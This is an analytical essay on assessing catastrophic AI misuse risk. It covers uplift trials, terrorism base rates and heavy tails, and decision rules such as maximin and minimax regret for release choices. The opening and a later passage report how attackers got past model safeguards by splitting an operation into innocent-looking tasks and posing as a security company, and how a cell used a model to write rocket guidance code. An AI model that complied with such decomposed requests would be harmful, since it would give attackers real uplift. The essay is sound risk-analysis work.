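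In August 2025, Anthropic reported that one criminal had used its coding agent, Claude Code, in a campaign of data theft and extortion against at least 17 organisations. Another had used Claude to develop ransomware, which they sold for $400 to $1,200, and seemed unable to build the difficult parts without help. That November, Anthropic said that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broken into a few of them. It estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The group got past Claude's safeguards by splitting the operation into innocent-looking tasks and pretending to work for a security company.

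These reports show that real attackers use AI to save labour, and that some will work to get past a safeguard when the model is useful enough. They can't show how many others gave up or went elsewhere, because Anthropic sees only the misuse it detects on its own service. An attacker who switched to another company's model would no longer appear in its records.

### Novices, organised groups and states

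The evidence on cost applies best to novices who want money. They depend on tools made by other people and tend to drop a method when it stops making money, so a developer who quickly blocks the jailbreaks in circulation can expect to deter many of them. The ransomware seller shows the limits of this approach. If the model supplies the missing skill, getting past its safeguards may be the only large obstacle left, and one person who does so can sell the result to the rest. A developer can expect novices who want mass deaths to run short of time, money or laboratory skill, but can't expect them to lose interest.

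Organised criminals also respond when attacks become harder or more expensive, mainly by changing victims or tools. They can buy what they can't make, so the price of a working jailbreak is a better measure of how hard misuse is for them than the hours a novice would need. They also have the most to gain from comparing models, so safeguards on a single model will probably push much of their activity to others. Terrorist groups switched methods when airports became harder to attack, and a developer should expect them to respond to safeguards in the same way. A group can pool its members' savings and skills, which makes expensive or difficult attacks more manageable, but each extra member might reveal the plan.

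A developer has little reason to think cost will deter a state. A government can pay $2.5 million for a phone exploit and keep a team at work for years. Even so, the group that used Claude Code relied mostly on publicly available hacking tools, according to Anthropic, and rented its AI from a commercial service. States evidently use cheap methods when they are available. Blocking those methods makes states spend more, but they can usually afford it.

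## Rare experts and the arithmetic of the tail

Crime data cover the more common attackers, and intelligence agencies at least know which states to watch. Independent expert groups are rare and hard to watch, yet they account for 1,000 of the 1,040 deaths a year that the hypothetical system is expected to add. The 1,000 is based on 0.02 attempts a year, or one every 50 years. If the rate is 0.0002 instead, their toll falls to 10 and the total to 50.

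Novices and skilled teams together add 40 deaths a year, and each expert attempt adds 50,000. If experts make n attempts a year, the total is 40 + 50,000n deaths a year. The table compares this total with the earlier limit of 100 deaths a year.

| Expert attempts per year | One attempt every | Expected added deaths per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 17 years | 3,040 | Fails |
| 0.02 | 50 years | 1,040 | Fails |
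| 0.0012 | 833 years | 100 | Exactly at the limit |
| 0.0002 | 5,000 years | 50 | Passes |

The answer therefore depends on whether expert groups try more or less often than once every 833 years, but reliable records of terrorism go back only about 60 years.

### What fifty quiet years rule out

Suppose nobody has seen an attempt of this kind in 50 years. For independent attempts at a steady rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t years is again e^(−λt). To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the record, statisticians usually look for the one that would produce so quiet a record only 5% of the time:

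e^(−λt) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / t ≈ 3 / t

After 50 years without an attempt, the upper bound is about 0.06 attempts a year, the top row of the table. That record is therefore compatible with any total from 40 to 3,040 deaths a year. Lowering the bound to 0.0012 attempts a year would take about 2,500 years without an attempt.

The 95% confidence attached to this bound means that if the true rate were above 0.06, a record with so few events would turn up less than one time in 20. It doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 0.06.

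The formula's assumptions may not hold. If half of all attempts go unreported, the bound doubles to 0.12. Attempts may not be independent either, because a group that fails may well try again.

The steady rate is the weakest assumption. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) points out that a forecaster in 1864, going by history alone, would have expected no US president to be killed in office over the next 40 years, but assassins killed three. The zero-event bound would have done a little better, allowing up to 0.04 assassinations a year after 75 years without one, but the actual rate was 0.075. Most of the record on mass-casualty attacks comes from before capable AI models existed, so it can't show whether such models lead more people to attempt attacks.

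### Attacks without a typical size

The million deaths per successful expert attack is also a guess, and it is an average, which can be hard to estimate when a few attacks kill far more people than the rest. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, studied attacks worldwide from 1968 to mid-2006. The 9,101 attacks that killed anyone killed 4.35 people on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. The attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749, about 87 standard deviations above the average. If death tolls followed a bell curve, an attack that deadly would effectively never happen.

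Clauset and colleagues found that a power law fits the larger attacks much better. Under a power law, the chance that an attack is at least as severe as x is

P(X ≥ x) = (x / x_min)^(−(α − 1))

where x_min is the size at which the pattern begins and α sets how fast large attacks thin out. For deaths, α was 2.38 and x_min was 12. Attacks at least ten times as deadly are then 24 times as rare, but because each kills so many more people, total deaths fall only by a factor of 2.4 with each tenfold step in size. A distribution like this, where very large events are rare but still common enough to matter, has a heavy tail.

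If α is below 2, total harm grows with each step, and the formula has no finite average. Clauset and colleagues estimated an α of 1.5 for chemical and biological attacks, counting people killed or injured, but they had only 19 such attacks. The nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway accounted for 5,012 of the roughly 5,200 casualties, or 96%, and they warn that the database's figure for that attack is too high.

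These curves give only very rough estimates when extrapolated to an attack with a million casualties. The curve for all attacks implies one about every 200,000 years, while the curve for chemical and biological attacks implies one every 2,000 years. Varying α by one standard error (0.2) in either direction gives a range of 130 to 32,000 years for the second estimate.

Even within the range of the data, the choice of curve matters. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) put the probability of an attack as large as the one on New York occurring between 1968 and 2007 at 11% with one plausible curve and 35% with another. Both estimates are high enough to show that the attack was not a statistical outlier. The paper also found that chemical and biological attacks contributed little to this risk, despite their heavier tail, because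 they had been so rare at every size. Its method assumes that whatever produces terrorism stays roughly the same.

A heavy tail would make the invented system's figures hard to check even if expert attacks were common. If one successful attack in 100 killed 100 million people and the rest killed nobody, the average would still be a million deaths. But there would be an 82% chance that the first 20 successful attacks killed nobody, and an analyst who relied on that record would put the danger at zero.

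### A cult and a government scientist

Two real cases closely resemble the invented expert groups. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult, had thousands of followers, assets estimated at hundreds of millions of dollars, and a leader who wanted mass deaths. Seiichi Endo, who had done graduate work in biology at Kyoto University, ran its biological programme. From 1990 the cult tried to spread botulinum toxin around Tokyo, and in 1993 it sprayed anthrax from the roof of one of its buildings. Neighbours complained about the smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill.

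The geneticist Paul Keim and colleagues examined anthrax from the site and reported in 2001 that it matched a strain used in animal vaccines, which is close to harmless. The cult had more success with sarin, which killed seven people in Matsumoto in 1994 and more than a dozen on the Tokyo subway the next year, although the subway sarin was impure and the release method crude. Richard Danzig and colleagues, who interviewed imprisoned members for a 2011 study, concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to such groups than biological ones.

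Aum's failure suggests that a group with money, intent and a trained biologist may still lack the particular skills a weapon requires. It is also the best historical argument for worrying about AI, because the cult used the wrong strain, a mistake that a knowledgeable adviser might have caught and a good model might catch too. Nobody can say whether catching it would have been enough, because the cult also failed with a different agent.

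The second case involved much more skill and far fewer resources. In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had spent decades working on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. The National Research Council reviewed the FBI's science in 2011 and found that the science alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from.

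If the FBI was right, one employee with the right training and access managed what a rich cult could not, and he would have learned little from a chatbot. But he doesn't seem to have wanted mass deaths. Some of the letters included an instruction to take penicillin, and investigators suggested that he hoped a scare would revive support for his vaccine work.

Safeguards on a model might not have applied to someone like Ivins, whom the Army had vetted. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says that it exempts some vetted customers from the classifiers that block dangerous biology. One large life sciences company can use up to 10,000 such exemptions. Researchers need them for legitimate work, and Anthropic now grants them to named individuals instead of whole organisations.

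Aum wanted to kill large numbers of people but didn't have the skill to do it. The sender of the letters was skilled enough but probably had no such aim. Whether an expert group has made any attempts in the last 50 years therefore depends on how strictly an analyst defines such an attempt.

| Cases counted as expert attempts | Attempts per year | Upper bound at 95% confidence | Expected added deaths at the observed rate |
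|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0.06 | 40 |
| One | 0.02 | 0.095 | 1,040 |
| Both | 0.04 | 0.13 | 2,040 |

Counting releases instead of groups would change the numbers again, because by some counts Aum alone made about ten attempts with biological agents.

Two cases are too few to show how common such people are or what usually stops them. People can cite Aum as evidence that biological weapons are very hard to make, or the anthrax letters as evidence that one trained person is enough. Both cases are known because the attackers went ahead and investigators traced them. Groups that gave up early, or that the police stopped quietly, are missing from the record.

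### Do experts need the help?

One good argument for leaving experts out of the calculation is that uplift is only what AI adds, and an expert can already do a lot without it. A specialist knows which papers to read and has colleagues to ask. On this view, the people most able to cause a catastrophe gain the least from a model, and the novices it helps most are too unskilled to use what they learn.

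In the example, the invented system raises an expert group's chance of success by five percentage points. At one attempt every 50 years, the total would fall to 100 deaths only if that increase were 0.3 points or less.

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a September review by Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), partly supports the argument. They expect specialists to gain speed, breadth and help with troubleshooting, but little basic competence. However, people with some university biology should gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers. Experts can use a model to work in a neighbouring field they don't know. States, and groups with similar resources, may gain less in relative terms but more in absolute terms.

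AI can add more to an expert's absolute chance of success than to a novice's, because building a weapon takes several kinds of skill and failing at any one of them ruins the project. Suppose there are five steps. A novice has a 5% chance at each, and AI raises each to 20%. An expert group has a 90% chance at four of them but only 5% at the fifth, where it has no specialist, and AI raises that to 50%.

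| | Chance of success without AI | Chance with AI | Relative gain | Added chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.00003% | 0.032% | About 1,000 times | 0.03 percentage points |
| Expert group | 3.3% | 33% | 10 times | 30 percentage points |

These figures are invented too, but they show why a trial that reports only relative gains could lead a developer to focus on the wrong attackers. The group could instead recruit the missing specialist, in which case AI would add less. But recruiting someone for a mass killing is dangerous because that person might go to the police. Using a model avoids that risk, although its developer might still report the group.

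The trials of 2025 and 2026 mostly tested novices. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports on the Active Site laboratory trial, in which novices with language models did no better overall than those with only the internet. It did find signs of partial progress, as more participants with models got through 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. The models often supplied wrong genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Pooling all the tasks gave an estimated 1.4-fold gain in success on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62, so a small loss remains possible.

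Novices gained much more on computer-based tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found that novices with access to models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with models also beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. On many tests the models did better alone than novices did using them, which suggests that the novices couldn't tell good answers from bad.

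Results from the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of laboratory troubleshooting questions, weaken the claim that experts have nothing to learn. Chan and colleagues report that virologists scored 22.1% on questions within their own specialities, while the leading model scored 43.8%. Answering questions in writing is much less than completing an experiment, but there is clearly room to help an expert.

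The most direct evidence on experts comes from a developer's tests of its own model. Anthropic's current CB-2 threshold is for a model that could replace scarce specialists, letting a well-resourced team develop a new chemical or biological weapon without recruiting such a specialist. In its June 2026 system card, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed this threshold, but called the judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. It thought that the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards.

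For the next version, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic asked specialists to rate the model's help with a catastrophic scenario from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning that the model saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in adjacent fields. Two of the three chemists thought it comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and the third gave it 0. None of the specialists rated it equal to a world-leading expert. Its plans tended to be optimistic and to obscure practical obstacles, and some of its figures were guesses. Users who knew how to challenge it caught these errors more often, while others carried them forward, so one of the model's main faults hinders experts less than novices.

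Anthropic also ran an exercise on a harmless problem, protecting a crop from an engineered disease. It paired five biologists with people skilled at using language models, and two of the biologists also had specialists in plant disease on their teams. The graders couldn't reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists', and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. This result would be expected if the model could make up for a missing speciality. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much the model added. It also didn't test whether anyone could make a plan work in a laboratory.

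Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 does not cross the threshold. An outside post, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, agrees that this is likely but objects that the finding rests on subjective ratings from perhaps fewer than ten experts. Those ratings are a weak basis for estimating the most important term in the sum.

A case from outside biology shows attackers using AI to fill such a gap. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a weapons cell in northern Yemen that was already working on rockets. It had the hardware and the intent, and it used Claude in place of software engineers to write guidance code. Safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The cell fired a guided rocket, and the test seems to have failed, since its members asked Claude why within hours. But software is the easiest thing for a language model to supply,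 so the case is weak evidence about skills that people learn at a laboratory bench.

AI could also increase the maximum harm an attack can do. Suppose an expert group has a 10% chance of killing a million people without AI. If a model leaves that chance unchanged but helps the group design something twice as deadly, each attempt adds 100,000 expected deaths, double the figure in the invented system. An analyst who measured only the added chance of success would record no uplift. Chan and colleagues found no published case in which researchers had used AI to design a new human pathogen and confirmed that it worked. They do report that researchers used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of these worked.

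So experts probably gain less than novices relative to what they could already do, but that doesn't justify treating their gain as zero. In *Thoughts on Governing Catastrophic AI Misuse Risk*, the forum writer Ben_N (2026), who describes himself as a relatively uninformed outsider, worries most about people who already have knowledge, laboratory access and intent.

### An impossible defence or a guessed weight

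A worst-case argument that includes expert groups sets a standard nobody can meet. If the limit is an average of one added death per attempt, safeguards on the invented system would have to stop all but one in 50,000 expert attempts. The rule behind the zero-event bound also applies to tests, so showing this at 95% confidence would take about 150,000 expert attempts with no successes.

A developer can define the attacker class to exclude experts, as several companies' frameworks do when they set their thresholds. This makes the argument manageable, and it may well be sound, but it doesn't cover most of the expected deaths.

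A probability-weighted argument includes the experts, but the weight it gives them is a guess. An analyst who writes 0.02 will conclude that the system is unsafe, and one who writes 0.0002 will conclude that it is safe, even if they agree about everything else. Averaging the two rates isn't neutral, because the higher one dominates the average. If they are equally likely, the expected total is 545 deaths a year. To approve the system, an analyst deciding between these rates would have to be about 95% sure of the lower one. An analyst who began undecided and then saw 50 quiet years would be only 73% sure.

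Readers can at least dispute the guess, whereas they have to notice for themselves that a definition has left someone out. But they can easily mistake a figure like 0.0002 for a measurement once it has been copied into a spreadsheet.

Developers have little control over how often expert groups make attempts, but they can make their risk assessments less dependent on that rate. Some decision rules avoid relying on a single guessed weight, and even the zero-event bound gives a usable target. Fifty years without an attempt put that bound at 0.06 attempts a year. At that rate, the hypothetical system would stay within its limit if safeguards cut the uplift to experts by 98%. Showing that reduction in tests would take about 150 failed expert attempts instead of 150,000, but the tests wouldn't show whether real attempts will stay as rare over the next 50 years.

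## Decision rules when the mix of attackers is unknown

Statisticians have argued since the 1940s about how to make decisions when nobody trusts the probabilities. The rules they proposed can lead to different choices even in a very small problem. Suppose a developer has a model that could help attackers, and doesn't know which attackers it will face. The developer can release the model openly, release it with safeguards, or offer it only to vetted users. The table shows the loss from each option in three possible states of the world. The figures are invented and combine the harm from misuse with the value of legitimate work that restrictions prevent.

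| | Casual attackers only | Amateurs sharing jailbreaks | An expert group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | 0 | 60 | 100 |
| Safeguarded release | 10 | 20 | 80 |
| Vetted users only | 40 | 40 | 50 |

The developer can't use dominance to rule out any option here, because each option is the best one in some state. Dominance means dropping an option if another never does worse and sometimes does better, which requires no knowledge of attackers. The economist Charles Manski (2019) reports in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that nearly everyone in the field accepts this principle.

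### Three rules and three answers

A risk analyst would use expected loss. With w(s) for the probability of state s and L(a, s) for the loss from option a in that state, the analyst picks the option with the lowest

Σₛ w(s) · L(a, s)

Suppose the weights are 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. Open release then has an expected loss of 0.9 × 0 + 0.09 × 60 + 0.01 × 100, or 6.4, and wins easily. (The 0.01 is the chance that an expert group is trying at all, not the share of attackers who are experts.)

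Maximin needs no weights. Abraham Wald, a statistician at Columbia University, made it famous in the 1940s. It picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which for losses means the lowest value of

M(a) = the largest L(a, s) over all states s

The worst outcomes are 100, 80 and 50, so maximin picks vetted users.

Leonard Savage, another American statistician, put forward minimax regret in 1951. Regret is the gap between an option's loss and the lowest loss available in the same state:

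r(a, s) = L(a, s) − the smallest L(b, s) over all options b

If the attacker is an expert group, the developer loses at least 50 whichever option it chooses, so only losses beyond 50 count as regret in that column. The rule picks the option whose largest regret is smallest.

| | Expected loss | Largest loss | Regret, casual | Regret, amateurs | Regret, experts | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
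| Open release | **6.4** | 100 | 0 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Safeguarded release | 11.6 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 30 | **30** |
| Vetted users only | 40.1 | **50** | 40 | 20 | 0 | 40 |

The three rules pick three different options. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, thinks this is unavoidable. When no option dominates, a decision-maker can call a choice reasonable by some rule but not optimal.

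A worse catastrophe also affects the rules differently. If the expert column is multiplied by ten, to 1,000, 800 and 500, the largest regret rises to 300 for safeguarded release but stays at 40 for vetted users, so minimax regret now picks vetted users, as maximin does. Expected loss still picks open release, at 15.4 compared with 18.8 and 44.6 for the other two options.

Under minimax regret, the choice switches to vetted users once the expert losses grow by more than a third. Under expected loss, it stays at open release until they have grown 27-fold, then changes to safeguarded release, and switches to vetted users only after a 96-fold increase. A developer who adopts minimax regret no longer has to guess how likely an expert attack is, but the decision depends much more on the guess about how bad one would be. That isn't obviously an improvement, because the average harm from such attacks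 is also very hard to estimate.

### The man with the ladder

Maximin seemed reasonable to Wald when no probability distribution over the states exists, or when the decision-maker doesn't know it. The case for it is strongest when an opponent chooses the state to do damage, as in a two-person game where one player's gain is the other's loss. Attackers choose their methods this way, which is why security engineers take the maximum over strategies. But no opponent decides whether an expert group exists, so assuming that one does needs some other justification.

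Maximin can also require a large sacrifice for a very small benefit. Suppose vetting hardly stops experts, so that the loss in the bottom right corner of the table is 79 instead of 50. Under maximin, the developer still chooses vetted users over safeguarded release, because 79 is less than 80. The developer then loses 30 more in a state that the analyst considers 90% likely, in order to lose 1 less in a state that is 1% likely. Under minimax regret, the developer would still choose safeguarded release.

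Savage's main complaint was that maximin can make evidence worthless. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972) imagines a man who suspects that his ladder is defective. Replacing it would lose him 1 unit. Using it would lose him 10 units through injury if it is defective and gain him 1 if it is sound. Under maximin, he should replace the ladder however many tests suggest that it is sound.

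To see why, suppose he has a free test that is wrong one time in twenty. If the ladder is defective and he follows the test, his average loss is 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 10, or 1.45. That is worse than the certain loss of 1 from buying a new ladder, so he ignores the test. If he compares regrets instead, he follows the test, because its regret is at most 0.05 × 9, or 0.45, while throwing away a sound ladder has a regret of 2.

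A developer who applied maximin to the table would be in the ladder owner's position, because red-teaming and threat intelligence would not change its choice unless they ruled out the expert state completely. Manski quotes Savage's 1951 description of maximin as "ultrapessimistic" and considers the way minimax regret handles trial data a practical reason to prefer it.

Savage didn't think minimax regret found the best option either. In his book, first published in 1954, he considers an even-money bet that internal combustion engines in American cars will be obsolete by 1970. The largest possible regret is the same for taking the bet and for refusing it, so the rule recommends tossing a coin. Savage expected his readers to find betting against obsolescence obviously sound. People often know something useful about a question even if they can't defend an exact probability, and minimax regret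 doesn't use that knowledge.

Savage would accept the rule when the largest regret it allows is small compared with what could go wrong under the alternatives. He thought this happened often in statistics, because easily obtained observations can shrink the largest regret. But the rule's largest regret in the table is 30, which is not a small fraction of the 40 and 50 for the other options. Analysts of expert attacks also lack easily obtained observations. In the preface to the later, 1972 edition, Savage listed minimax rules among the statistical methods he considered ill-founded.

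Savage also offered a reading of the rule that suits a panel better than a single developer, in which each column stands for a person instead of a state. One adviser is sure that only casual attackers matter, another worries about amateurs, and a third expects experts. Safeguarded release is the compromise that no adviser considers more than 30 worse than their own favourite. Savage admitted that this is undemocratic, because nine advisers who expect casual attackers would count for no more than one who expects experts. Advisers could also lie about their opinions to influence the result.

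### An option nobody chooses

A fourth option, withdrawing the model, has losses of 90, 90 and 0. Adding it to the original table lowers the smallest available loss in the expert column from 50 to 0, which raises the regret of every other option in that column by 50.

| | Largest regret without the fourth option | Largest regret with it |
|---|---|---|
| Open release | 50 | 100 |
| Safeguarded release | **30** | 80 |
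| Vetted users only | 40 | **50** |
| Withdraw the model | – | 90 |

Under minimax regret, the choice switches from safeguarded release to vetted users, even though withdrawal isn't chosen under any of the three rules and the first three options haven't changed. The statistician Herman Chernoff pointed out this behaviour in 1954 and considered it a very serious fault. He thought an undesirable option shouldn't affect the choice among the others, a condition economists call independence of irrelevant alternatives. Savage compares the switch to a shopper who hears that the butcher has geese and therefore asks for duck instead of chicken.

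An official who wanted access limited to vetted users could exploit this fault to get that result by insisting that withdrawal appear on the list of options, without ever arguing for withdrawal. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) finds that such failures are very common when planners use minimax regret.

Savage replied that Chernoff's objection would be fatal if anyone claimed that minimax regret identified the best option, but he regarded it only as a rule of thumb. When people disagree, it can even be sensible for a new option to change their choice between the existing ones. A banquet committee about to order chicken rather than duck might compromise on duck after learning that goose is available. The economist Amartya Sen argued in 1993 that we can't judge a choice by conditions like Chernoff's without considering its context. Manski questions whether violating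 the condition does any harm. When minimax regret picks a single option, he argues, no other option dominates it, so the decision-maker hasn't made an avoidable mistake.

Minimax regret satisfies a weaker condition. According to *Maximin Safety* (2015), adding an option that is never strictly the best in any state can't change how the rule ranks the others. Including withdrawal can change the choice in the table because withdrawal is the best option if the attacker is an expert group. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) uses a condition of this kind in its axioms for minimax regret.

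The zero in the expert column is therefore worth checking, because it implies that lost legitimate work, which gave withdrawal a loss of 90 in the other two states, counts for nothing in the expert state. If the developer counts the same loss of 90 in all three states, withdrawal does worse than the vetted-users option in every state and has no effect on the choice. The switch happens only if the loss from withdrawal in the expert state is less than 40. Anyone arguing about Chernoff's principle should therefore first check how they have counted the losses. A developer that runs its model on its own servers can nearly always withdraw it, so leaving that option out would be hard to justify.

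Every rule is open to some objection of this sort. Nordbrock (1974), in *A Rational Decision Criterion, the Iterated Minimax Regret Criterion*, lists eight desirable properties and reports that none of the common rules has them all. His iterated version of minimax regret does, but only for problems that meet certain conditions. Chernoff also found that no rule could meet all of his requirements. When he dropped one, the only rule that met the rest was to treat every state as equally likely.

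With equal weights, safeguarded release has the lowest average loss in the original table, at 36.7. But suppose the analyst splits the expert state into "expert biologists" and "expert chemists", with the same losses in each. There are now four states, and the vetted-users option has the lowest average loss, at 45 compared with 47.5 for safeguarded release, even though only the labels have changed. Maximin and minimax regret don't have this problem, because duplicate columns don't affect their results.

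### Splitting users between options

So far the developer has had to treat everyone alike. Manski has studied what happens when a planner can divide people between options, mainly with medical treatments in mind. Suppose treatment A cures between 50 and 60 patients in every 100, and treatment B cures between 30 and 90. Maximin picks A. Giving everyone A could forgo up to 40 cures and giving everyone B up to 30, so minimax regret picks B. If doctors can split the patients, minimax regret gives B to the share

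(U_B − L_A) / [(U_B − L_A) + (U_A − L_B)]

where U and L are the upper and lower limits for each treatment. That comes to 40/70, or 57%, and the largest regret falls to about 17 cures.

In the original table, giving safeguarded access to two thirds of users and requiring vetting for the rest cuts the largest regret from 30 to 20 only if an expert group is stuck with whichever kind of access it gets, as a patient is stuck with a treatment. A real group that failed the vetting would open a safeguarded account instead. The loss in the expert state would then be at least 80, rather than the average of 70, and the largest regret would again be at least 30.

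A developer could avoid this by tossing a weighted coin once and applying the result to everyone. Average regret, measured before the toss, would then be at most 20, but the developer would still end up with one of the original options and would have to explain the coin toss to a regulator.

### Several probability distributions at once

Most analysts know more about attackers than maximin or minimax regret lets them use, and less than expected loss demands. They can do what Brown and Cox recommended for terrorism, which is to keep an ambiguity set of probability distributions and judge each option by its highest expected loss across the set:

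the largest Σₛ P(s) · L(a, s) over all distributions P in the set

If the set contains a single distribution, the rule is expected loss. If it contains every possible distribution, the rule is maximin.

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the rule its theoretical basis in 1989. It can explain a well-known puzzle about betting. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people prefer to bet on the first urn whichever colour they have to name, and no single probability for the second urn can account for that. But if they think the second urn might hold anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls and judge each bet by its worst case, either colour has only a 40% chance of winning there, compared with 50% in the first urn.

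Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from assumptions about preferences. They kept the usual ones, such as a consistent ranking of options, and added two about mixtures. The first is that someone who prefers one option to another still prefers it after both are mixed, in the same proportion, with the same certain outcome. The second is that someone who likes two options equally likes a mixture of them at least as much as either, since mixing is a way to hedge. They proved that a person whose preferences meet these assumptions chooses as if ranking each option by its lowest expected value across some set of probability distributions. The theorem doesn't determine which distributions belong in the set, and choosing them is the hard part for an AI developer.

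One simple set comes from trusting the original weights for most of the probability and letting a share e of it fall anywhere. The most damaging place for that share is the worst state for each option, so the worst expected loss is

(1 − e) · expected loss + e · largest loss

| e | Open release | Safeguarded release | Vetted users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **6.4** | 11.6 | 40.1 |
| 0.1 | **15.8** | 18.4 | 41.1 |
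| 0.3 | 34.5 | **32.1** | 43.1 |
| 0.6 | 62.6 | 52.6 | **46.0** |
| 1 | 100 | 80 | **50** |

Open release is best until e reaches about 0.21, safeguarded release is best from there to about 0.49, and vetted users is best above that. Adding withdrawal to the list doesn't change these results, because each option's score depends only on its own losses. This rule therefore avoids Chernoff's objection.

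The value of e is another guess, but the developer only has to judge whether it is above or below 0.21. For the original table, the analyst could be quite badly wrong about the weights and open release would still be the right choice. If expert losses are ten times as large, the switching points fall to 0.017 and 0.079. An analyst would then have to be more than 98% sure of the original weights to recommend open release, and few people could be that sure about expert groups.

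A developer can also apply the formula to regrets, giving weight 1 − e to each option's average regret under the original weights and weight e to its largest regret. The rule again switches from open release to safeguarded release when e is about 0.21. But it then continues to favor safeguarded release up to e = 1, where it becomes ordinary minimax regret.

### Robust optimisation and attackers who move

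Engineers and operations researchers use the same idea under the name distributionally robust optimisation. They search a large space of possible decisions, rather than just three options, for the one whose worst-case expected loss is lowest. An early example is a 1958 paper by the economist Herbert Scarf about a shopkeeper deciding how much stock to order. The shopkeeper knows only the average demand and how much it varies, and orders the amount that does best under the least favourable distribution of demand that fits those two facts.

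Modern versions often start from recorded data and include every distribution within a chosen distance of it. More data justifies a smaller distance. This could work for fraud, where a large developer may see thousands of attempts. For expert groups there is almost no data, so the distance would be a matter of judgement.

The set of possible mixes also has to be wide enough to cover how attackers will react to the decision. In the earlier example with two routes into a model, hardening route A alone was the better choice only if fewer than about 44% of its users switched to route B. The same limit applies to e, if e is the share of attacks that may now go anywhere. An analyst who set e from past variation in the mix of attacks might choose 0.05, which could be far too low once attackers respond to the change.

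Clymer and colleagues' safety case for misuse uses conservative estimates, which work in much the same way as this rule. Setting every input to its most alarming plausible value gives the worst expected harm over a set in which all the inputs can be bad at once. If the number of attempts, the chance of success and the deaths per success could each be three times the best estimate, the conservative figure for expected deaths is 27 times the best estimate. But if the three errors are independent, they are very unlikely to all be that large. If a factor of three is the 95% bound on each input and the errors are lognormal, the 95% bound on the product is about 6.7 times the best estimate. An ambiguity set that left out the most extreme combinations would reduce the "crying wolf" that Clymer and colleagues worry about, but somebody would have to defend the assumption that the errors are independent.

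### Guarding targets when attackers' aims are unknown

The security games described earlier usually require the defender to know what the attacker wants. In *Regret-Based Optimization and Preference Elicitation for Stackelberg Security Games with Uncertainty*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2014) consider a defender who knows only a range for each target's value to the attacker. They note that in counter-terrorism, assigning probabilities within the range can be nearly as hard as estimating the values themselves. Earlier work used maximin, which they think is far too cautious.

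Their example has three targets and one guard, whose time the defender can divide among the targets. The defender's results are as follows (higher is better):

| | If guarded | If unguarded |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | −6 | −7 |
| Target 2 | 5 | −6 |
| Target 3 | 3 | −5 |

Maximin puts the guard on target 1 all the time, because an attack there has the worst result. But guarding target 1 improves that result by only 1. If the attacker prefers target 2, the defender gets −6 when guarding that target would have secured 5, a regret of 11. Minimax regret gives the three targets 34%, 44% and 22% of the guard's time, which reduces the largest regret to 6.2. The average result of an attack on target 1 worsens slightly, from −6 to about −6.7, while the average result of an attack on target 2 improves from −6 to about −1.2.

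AI developers can face the same choice when they decide which safeguards to fund. A developer might spend its whole budget on the most frightening kind of misuse, even though no available safeguard does much against it, and neglect work that would reduce other kinds of misuse.

Nguyen and colleagues also use regret to decide what to find out next. In their method, an expert says whether the attacker's values at one target lie in the upper or lower half of their ranges, and the program picks the target for which the answer should most reduce the largest regret. In games with 20 targets, their best practical way of choosing questions reduced regret significantly faster than choosing at random. They tested this only on computer-generated games. *Making the most of our regrets*, a later paper by Nguyen, Delle Fave and colleagues, applies the approach to protecting wildlife and has co-authors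 from the Uganda Wildlife Authority.

For the release decision, research that ruled out the expert state would cut the largest regret from 30 to 10, while research that ruled out only the amateurs would leave it at 30. A developer with money for one study should therefore investigate experts. The developer would still choose safeguarded release in both cases, so it should expect the study to provide reassurance more than a change of plan.

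### Looking for the conditions that break a plan

Robert Lempert and his colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed robust decision making in the early 2000s for problems where the parties can't agree on probabilities. Analysts usually start with a plan somebody already favours. They run it through a computer model under thousands of combinations of assumptions, search the results for the conditions under which the plan fails, and revise the plan to deal with them. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask whether those conditions are likely enough to justify the revision.

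Lempert and David Groves did this for a water agency in Southern California. They found that its long-term plan performed worst if rainfall dropped sharply, climate change cut the supply of imported water and less rain soaked into the ground, all at once. The agency could then discuss that combination instead of a single forecast. RAND researchers including Lempert also used the method in 2007 to compare ways for the US government to support terrorism insurance, when nobody could agree on how likely a large attack was.

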